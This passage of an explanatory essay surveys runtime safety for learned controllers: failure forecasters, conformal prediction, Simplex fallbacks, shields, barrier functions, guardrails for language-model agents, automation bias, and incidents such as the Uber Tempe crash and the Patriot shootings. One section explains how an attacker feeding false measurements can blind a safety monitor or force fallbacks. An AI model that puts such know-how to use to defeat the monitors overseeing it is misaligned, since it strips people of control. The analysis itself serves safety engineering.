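| Car's distance from centre | Cautious | 2 | 97 | 98.5% | 61% |

The cautious forecast predicted almost every violation of the aircraft's distance limit, but this was probably the easiest of the three tasks. In many runs, the network followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline. Once an aircraft is over the limit and taxiing parallel to the centreline, it takes little skill to predict that it will still be over the limit a second later, and the scores count these continuing violations along with new ones. For the aircraft's direction,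 where violations were less common, the cautious forecast raised more than two false alarms for every correct one.

The lead time is also sometimes shorter than three seconds, because a forecast counts as correct even if the violation comes after one second. Forecasts covering 12 seconds were less accurate overall. Each prediction took about 2 milliseconds, and the model needed about 175 megabytes of memory when loaded and up to 700 while running. Sharifi and colleagues measured this on a powerful data-centre processor rather than the kind of computer a vehicle would carry.

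The forecaster was tested on the last fifth of each run after training on earlier parts of the same runs, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle the new conditions an emergency can bring. It also needs a reliable measurement of the vehicle's distance from the limit. An aircraft can get this from satellite positioning, but a car can't measure its distance from a pedestrian its sensors haven't detected.

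### Predicting a crash from the current state

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, estimated the probability of a dangerous event directly from the current state of the system and its surroundings. They used a simulated moon lander and a simulated walking robot. The lander's training data contained about 12,600 safe states for every critical one, so a model that always predicted "safe" would have been right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

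They dealt with this imbalance in three stages. A first model gave each state a danger score and discarded the clearly safe states, removing 95 per cent of the safe states and keeping 99.3 per cent of the critical ones. A second model learned to classify the remaining states. Finally, they adjusted the second model's last layers using only runs that had ended in a critical event.

The finished system recognised 99.18 per cent of critical states and 99.06 per cent of safe ones. If critical states were as rare in use as in the training data, it would raise about 119 false alarms for each correct one. For the walking robot, the rates were 93 and 92 per cent. There were about 15,600 safe states for each critical one, so the system would raise about 1,400 false alarms for each correct one. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms per correct one but miss more critical states.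 For the lander, the critical label marked the step at which the event occurred, so the result gives little indication of how much warning a controller would get.

### Conformal prediction

None of these monitors guarantees how often it will be right. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), adds such a guarantee to any model. It replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

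Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers compare nine of its estimates with the true distances and sort the errors, in metres:

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 3.0

For 80 per cent coverage with n errors sorted from smallest to largest, the margin is the error at position (n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up. Here that is the eighth error, 1.7 metres. If the network's next estimate is 30 metres, the range is 28.3 to 31.7 metres.

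This works because the next error, when ranked with the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It exceeds 1.7 metres only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20 per cent probability. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network or assume a bell curve, and calculating the range in the car takes one addition and one subtraction. The monitor can raise an alarm if the range is too wide for the car to plan safely or if it includes a distance at which the car must brake.

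Very high coverage requires a lot of data. To limit the chance that the range misses the true distance to one in a billion, engineers need at least 999,999,999 measured errors. With fewer, the only range that meets this limit is one that includes every possible distance.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions. In the earlier power-cut example, dark streets made up 0.1 per cent of encounters. A method with 99 per cent coverage could give a wrong range on every dark street if it was right 99.1 per cent of the time elsewhere.

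### Coverage when conditions change

The ranking argument assumes that the new error is as likely to be the largest as any of the old ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, does not hold under distribution shift. In the example, coverage falls from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent when the power fails and half of all encounters are on dark streets.

If engineers know how much more common each condition has become, they can reweight the old errors and restore the guarantee, as with test results. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Let a be the miss rate that the method aims for in its next range. After each decision, it applies the update

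new a = a + g × (target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the range failed to include the truth and 0 if it did, and g controls how quickly the method reacts. With a target of 10 per cent and g = 0.005, each miss lowers a by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

Gibbs and Candès prove that this keeps the average miss rate close to the target however conditions change. If a starts at the target, the difference after T decisions is at most

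(0.9 + g) / (g × T) = 181 / T

At ten decisions a second, it takes about 30 minutes to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. The misses in that time can all occur close together. When the street lights go out, the method could give 23 wrong ranges in a row before *a* falls below zero and the range expands to include every distance. That takes 2.3 seconds, more than three times the braking system's time limit.

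A larger g speeds up the reaction. With g = 0.05, three misses are enough, but the range then swings between being far too wide and far too narrow. The method also needs feedback soon after each decision on whether its range was right. A radar could supply the true distance, but if the network misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects that person, the method gets no signal to widen its range.

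## Fallback controllers and hard limits on what the model may do

When a monitor raises an alarm, another controller has to take over early enough to prevent harm. Most designs for this descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller, such as a neural network, with a simple fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. Engineers verify the fallback and the switching rule, but not the network. The design suits black-box models because its safety argument holds for any command the network might give.

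### Switching while the fallback can still work

Suppose a network is driving a car at 15 metres per second (34 mph) towards a stationary lorry. The fallback slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, and needs 0.3 seconds to take over. Before the car stops, it travels

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres

The system therefore has to switch while the lorry is still at least 23.25 metres away. If it waits until 20 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 6 metres per second. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, which raises the threshold to 24.75 metres.

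The rule doesn't have to detect a mistake. If the network was about to brake anyway, switching to the fallback controller was unnecessary but probably harmless.

Al-Eryani warns that engineers often confuse safe states with recoverable ones. A car 10 metres from the lorry and travelling at 15 metres per second is in a safe state because it hasn't hit anything, but no fallback can stop it in time. The switching rule has to act while the state is still recoverable. In Al-Eryani's model, the fallback must also be able to act more strongly than the network, or it couldn't undo what the network had done.

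### Variants of the design

In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network while the system is running. The paper applies this to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining normally undermines earlier test results, but the Simplex guarantee still holds because it never depended on the network.

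Verifying the fallback can be difficult if it has to do more than brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation. At each step, the fallback proposes a short plan, which for a car might be to brake for three seconds and then stay put. A checker calculates whether the car would remain safe if it carried out the network's next command and then followed the plan. If so, the system executes the command and stores the plan. If not, the system follows the last plan that passed. Because each plan is checked before it is used, the fallback can also be a neural network. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, this method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

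Shielding blocks individual commands. Before the system enters service, engineers list its possible states and mark the forbidden ones. They then mark every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeat this until they find no more. While the system is running, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Suppose a warehouse robot must not fall down a staircase. If it is moving fast one square from the edge, it hasn't fallen, but no action can save it, so the shield must also block the actions that lead to that state. The method works best for small problems, because describing a system by just 20 quantities with ten levels each gives 10^20 states.

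Control barrier functions can adjust a command instead of blocking it. Engineers choose a formula, h, for the remaining safety margin, so that the system is safe as long as h is at least zero. A filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is how fast the margin would change under the command, and α is a positive constant. A command can reduce a large margin quickly, but it can't reduce a margin of zero at all. If the inequality holds at every moment, a system that starts out safe stays safe.

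For the car, the margin is the distance to the lorry minus the braking distance, or h = d − v²/12. With α = 1 per second, the inequality limits the car's acceleration to

a ≤ 6 × (h/v − 1)

At 15 metres per second and 33.75 metres from the lorry, h is 15 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 26.25 metres, it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and at 18.75 metres it has to brake fully. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the network's, so it usually makes small corrections. This version assumes the brakes respond instantly. For slower brakes, engineers would also subtract the distance the car covers during the delay. In more complicated systems, it can be hard to find a formula that always leaves at least one permitted command.

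Real-time reachability calculates on board which states the system could get into before the fallback takes effect. The calculation has to finish before the next command is due, so it starts with a rough but safe overestimate and refines it while time remains. If it can't show in time that the next command is safe, the fallback takes over. A slow computer therefore triggers the fallback more often but doesn't make the system unsafe. Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2014 on a pendulum balanced upright. It more than doubled the range of states in which the unverified controller could operate, compared with an earlier way of setting the switching rule.

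### What the guarantee depends on

All these methods need a correct model of the physical system. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, a car that switches to the fallback at 23.25 metres hits the lorry at almost 9 metres per second. Designing for the wet road raises the threshold to 32.6 metres, so the fallback interrupts the network more often on dry roads.

A monitor can work as designed and still cause harm if its designers misjudged what could happen. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. Software on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the software reset a data connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying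 to recover.

The model also has to include other controllers that affect the same system. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) gives the example of a telecommunications network in which one controller increases capacity while another cuts resources to save energy. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. A fallback that engineers verified on its own may therefore fail when another controller changes the conditions it relies on.

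The fallback also needs enough time. Some monitors combine several recent measurements to filter out errors, so they react to an older state. If a monitor needs five measurements, taken at ten per second, to estimate the car's position, the estimate is 0.4 seconds old. The car travels another 6 metres in that time, so the threshold rises from 23.25 to 29.25 metres.

Finally, the fallback needs a safe state to reach. An aircraft in flight has none, so its fallback has to be a working flight controller, which is much harder to verify than a rule that applies the brakes.

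### Corrupted measurements

The switching rule depends on accurate measurements. If the same camera supplies both the network and the monitor, both may miss the lorry. An attacker can also feed the monitor false data. Al-Eryani examines this problem in mobile networks, where some measurements come from users' phones.

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the lorry, and an attacker controls one of them. If one reads 20 metres and the other 40, the monitor can't tell which is right. With three sensors, the two that the attacker doesn't control agree, so the monitor can follow the majority. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for measurements without random noise. If an attacker controls q measurements, a monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting the network unnecessarily only if the measurements still show whether the system is in danger after any 2q of them are removed.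 Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe state and a dangerous one produce identical measurements, and the monitor can't distinguish them however much computing power it has.

Al-Eryani demonstrates the attack in a simulated network of six cells, where a load deviation above 1 counts as an overload. The network has eight measurements and can tolerate an attacker who controls one, but the simulated attacker controls two. A monitor that accepted the false measurements never switched to the fallback, and the deviation reached 52.9. A more cautious monitor checked every state consistent with the measurements and switched when the worst of them came close to the limit, and the deviation peaked at 0.58. However, an attacker can still disrupt normal operation by pushing the system up to the switching threshold, which forces the fallback to take over whenever the attacker chooses.

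Measurements that attackers can't influence help the monitor. In the simulation, with three trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor could cope even if an attacker controlled all six of the other measurements. With only two trusted counters, it could tolerate an attacker who controlled two measurements if the counters were neighbours, but only one if they were on opposite sides of the network.

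The results come from a simplified linear model. Al-Eryani found that an error of less than 1 per cent in such a model can change the calculated tolerance by a factor of three. When measurements are noisy, the cautious monitor's guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

### Commands that do harm later

A fallback that prevents collisions won't stop a car that needs fuel from passing the last petrol station on its route. Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated such faults in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. A car had to visit checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal on limited fuel, while a faulty planner gave it commands that were safe for the moment but could make the mission fail. They ran 108 simulations with each safeguard.

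| Safeguard | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Check of the mission's current status | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission status | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex system detected none of these faults because its rule covered only driving safety. The check of the mission's current status detected many of them but saved no missions on average, probably because it often intervened too late. The last method simulated each command's consequences before the car carried it out, but more than a quarter of missions still failed.

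The better result required someone to list the mission's requirements. Tsai and Hariri could do this because they had designed the mission, but real journeys have requirements that nobody thinks to list. Their planner also followed fixed rules, and they tried a learned controller only in a smaller pilot with 36 runs per method.

### Why several models fail together

If a verified fallback is too hard to build, engineers might have several learned models vote instead. If each of two pedestrian detectors misses one person in 1,000, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters.

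But suppose all the misses happen in the 1 per cent of encounters with a low sun, where each detector misses one person in ten. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent within the low-sun encounters, both detectors miss the same person in one in 100 of them, or one in 10,000 encounters overall. That is 100 times more often than multiplying their overall miss rates would predict.

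The experiment by Knight and Leveson described earlier shows this effect in ordinary programs. Students at two universities wrote versions of a missile-defence program without communicating with each other. On average, a version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently, with 99 per cent confidence.

Butler and Finelli calculated how much the system's failure rate depends on this assumption. Suppose the three voting versions from the earlier example run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system will fail about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its failure rate could be anywhere from zero to once in 100 hours.

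In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

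Voting still helped, reducing average failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68 per cent never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single program. An engineer who picked three programs would probably get a much better system, but might get no improvement.

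*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30 per cent of that expected. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or prompts.

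These two experiments tested programs that models had written, and models that make decisions directly could behave differently. However, a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues suggests that models making direct decisions also share errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made particularly similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

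### A simple backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show that engineers can multiply probabilities if the backup is simple enough to have no faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose computerised shutdown system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. A secondary shutdown system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

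Let pA be the probability that the complicated system fails when it is needed, and pB the probability that the simple one contains any fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. The probability that both fail is then at most

pA × pB

Two unreliable systems may both fail on the same difficult case, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. The main system's failure rate can be multiplied by pB, however, because pB is the probability that the backup contains a fault, and a failure of the main system on one particular occasion is no evidence of whether the backup contains one.

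The formula leaves out mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding about when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability, C, for these:

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider one in 100,000 a reasonable value for C, and one in 1,000 for each of the others. The result is 1.1 in 100,000. Making both systems ten times more reliable reduces it only to about 1.0 in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared mistakes. A target of one in a billion would require evidence that such mistakes are far less likely than British nuclear regulators have normally been willing to accept.

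The main system can be a neural network, since the formula doesn't depend on how it works. Even if the network failed in every emergency, the bound would rise only to about one in 1,000, as long as the backup's requirements still held. Without a backup, the system would then fail in every emergency.

The same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that shuts off a complicated controller. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such a monitor creates a new risk of false alarms. If a false alarm is dangerous, as on Flight 903, they suggest the probability of a fault that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. Aviation guidelines already suggested that a level C controller with a level A monitor could meet the requirements for level A. EASA's current guidance rules this out for neural networks, although the approach looks promising.

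### Limits on the damage

Engineers can also limit the damage from a controller's errors without checking whether its decisions are right. Financial markets have decades of experience with such limits. Two well-known failures, the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's losses in 2012, show what these limits can and can't do. In both cases automated trading caused harm faster than people could respond, though neither involved a learned model.

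On 6 May 2010, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the report by US market regulators, the program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price or time. Other automated traders bought and resold the contracts, which increased the volume, so the program sold even faster. Prices fell sharply until an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover.

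The safeguard didn't need to identify the cause, but it covered only the futures. Many shares kept falling, and some traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from recent values. Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and later added price bands outside which trades can't take place.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a written limit but did not enforce it. On 1 August 2012, one of its eight servers was missing new software, which reactivated an old, defective function. The firm's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit but no automatic control to enforce it. Staff made things worse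 during the incident by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

If a separate program had blocked any order that would take the account's holdings above $2 million, and prices had moved by no more than 10 per cent, the loss on those holdings would have been at most $200,000. This bound doesn't depend on why the system was sending the orders. But a limit on holdings doesn't stop the system from repeatedly buying at a high price and selling at a lower one, which can lose a lot of money while its holdings stay small. The firm would also have needed a limit on total losses or on the number of orders.

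### Agents without a safe state

A market can stop for five seconds without much harm, but language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, sending messages and using other software, often can't be stopped as safely. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database. If a monitor stops it halfway, some records may be in the old database, some in the new one and some in both, and doctors could see out-of-date prescriptions. Letting the agent continue may also be dangerous, and there may be no simple program that can finish the job.

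The agent's state is also difficult to define. Distance and speed are enough to work out whether a car can still stop. For an agent, the state may include thousands of files, messages that people have already read, and the actions of other agents. No equation predicts how a colleague will respond to a mistaken email, and the agent can't unsend it once the colleague has acted on it.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, address a related problem in conversations. An instruction such as "do not escalate conflict" must be turned into a test that software can apply while the model is running, and a conversation can gradually become harmful even if each reply is acceptable by itself. Their system uses a second model to check proposed replies and block, replace or redirect them. They have used it in autism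 therapy at home and in schools, but they acknowledge that it gives no absolute guarantee, because the state is uncertain and social norms are hard to define precisely.

Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones in which large models assist the system instead of controlling it directly. This works best when a verified controller already exists for the physical machine. For software agents, engineers can sometimes create a safe state themselves. A database can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, so that stopping halfway restores the original records. An email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a bank can enforce a spending limit that the agent cannot change. Engineers have to build such mechanisms for each kind of action, so an agent with general access to a computer can usually do things that none of them covers.

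## Human supervision when there are only seconds to act

Engineers often rely on a person, such as a driver or remote assistant, to handle failures that no fallback controller covers. That person must also act within the time budget.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Most of the evidence about drivers comes from simulators. The car drives itself until the driver has to take over, usually when an alarm sounds, and researchers measure the takeover time, which is how long the driver takes to steer or brake. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

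For the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the driver had 2.1 seconds to take over at 30 mph and 0.7 seconds at 45 mph, so the average takeover would come too late at either speed. Many drivers are also much slower than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over in a non-emergency at 70 mph in a simulator, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They could probably have acted faster in an emergency, but a designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others without enough time.

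A driver can also take hold of the wheel without understanding the traffic. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner, after about 2.1 seconds instead of 3.1, but generally made worse decisions.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as clip length increased up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes over after two seconds may therefore swerve into the next lane without knowing how fast the car behind is approaching.

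An alarm helps these drivers react sooner. But when a car's network misses a pedestrian, nothing triggers an alarm, so the driver has to notice the danger unaided.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second.

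Improving a model can make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain. Research has found that people detect failures less often when failures are rarer. Constant reliability can also reduce detection. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a flight simulation in which an automatic system monitored the engines while they handled other tasks. Participants detected about 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

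Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. People may do nothing because the aid gives no alert, or follow its advice when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students in a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the important events, while those whose aid gave no alert for the same events responded to only 59 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

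Experts also tend to follow wrong automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly. The radiologists did not have to answer within seconds, so haste alone doesn't explain the bias.

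### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
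|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes it back to vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
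| 2.6 | Changes it to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it to bicycle, directly in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Steers left at 39 mph |

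The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The classifier was probably a learned model, since the NTSB says the development of automated driving relies on machine learning. But several of the faults were design decisions. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

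Uber's engineers also designed the system to suppress any emergency braking for one second, because they worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would only make the collision less severe.

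The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. The lower figure is probably a little too low, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds that remained when it came out of a curve. A braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed, so a calculation based on distance gives the operator about 2.6 seconds after the curve. That is enough for somebody already watching the road, but earlier in the trip the same operator needed three seconds to take over after an alert.

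Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars.

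Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, partly to keep the two systems' radars from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the brakes enabled. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down greatly before it. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, when the real operator was still looking down.

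### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can detect, classify and shoot down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. People had programmed the classification criteria involved in the first shooting, so that shooting was not a failure of a learned model.

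The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the first aircraft, a British Tornado, came to be shot down on 22 March:

1. Ground crew check the Tornado's transponder, which should identify it as friendly, and find it working. The device later fails, probably because it loses power, and the airmen get no warning.
2. On its way back to Kuwait, the aircraft starts to descend. Its flight path now meets the Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
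3. The Patriot crew see a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They query the transponder and get no reply.
4. With about a minute to decide, they fire. Both airmen die.

The crew had more time than any driver in the takeover experiments, but they had little independent information to check the computer against. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

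Commanders then tried to add a human check by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the Patriot system. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Accounts of this second shooting differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

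According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" only as a preparation. The officer didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order unintentionally removed the extra human step and caused the system to fire. That step also failed in Central Command's version, where several people agreed because they all misread the same aircraft.

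The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights but only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, so even a very low error rate per flight could produce a few false targets. With the two friendly aircraft included, a crew that always trusted the system would have been right in nine of 11 engagements, and experience like this does little to teach people when to overrule it.

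The Board recommended more operator control, which would require different training. Officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley points out that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for people to control directly. More operator control therefore seems more useful against suspected aircraft, when a crew sometimes has time to wait.

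### Explanations under time pressure

A Patriot display could have explained its classification, for example by listing the transponder's silence as one of the reasons. But explanations don't reliably help people reject wrong advice. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), however, found that in difficult maze puzzles, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation made the answer easier to check.

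Checking takes time, however. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a 12-word explanation takes three seconds to read, which is longer than the driver has at 30 mph. A coloured box around each detected object would be quicker to understand, but the display can't put one around a pedestrian the network has missed.

Experiments that add time pressure still allow much more time than a driver has. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024), 28 specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct judgement in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors more severe. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024) used logic puzzles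 and found that time pressure changed which forms of AI assistance helped most. Neither experiment shows that explanations help people reject wrong advice within a few seconds.

Some remedies for automation bias deliberately slow people down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that measures such as making people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. A driver with two seconds to act doesn't have time for such measures, though a radiologist may.

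### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Remote assistants can be short of time even though self-driving cars generally stop and wait when they are unsure. A car waiting in a traffic lane can cause harm, and many cars may need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), which also reported the customer figure. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created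 a backlog and delayed some responses.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and each makes two requests an hour that take 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all takes 60,000 seconds of work an hour, or about 17 people working without a break. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 requests per car per hour, the fleet needs 250 people.

A staff of only 17 can answer 2,040 requests an hour, or one for each car every 29 minutes. A car that needs help after every 90 seconds of driving would then wait about 27 minutes each time. More than 90 per cent of the fleet would be waiting at any moment, even if every car could cross the junction safely once somebody answered.

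The delays also left at least three Waymo cars in the way of emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The incidents included holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters at two fires. The flood of requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so crews who needed a stalled car moved had trouble reaching anyone who could help. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately might not be able to clear such a jam, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

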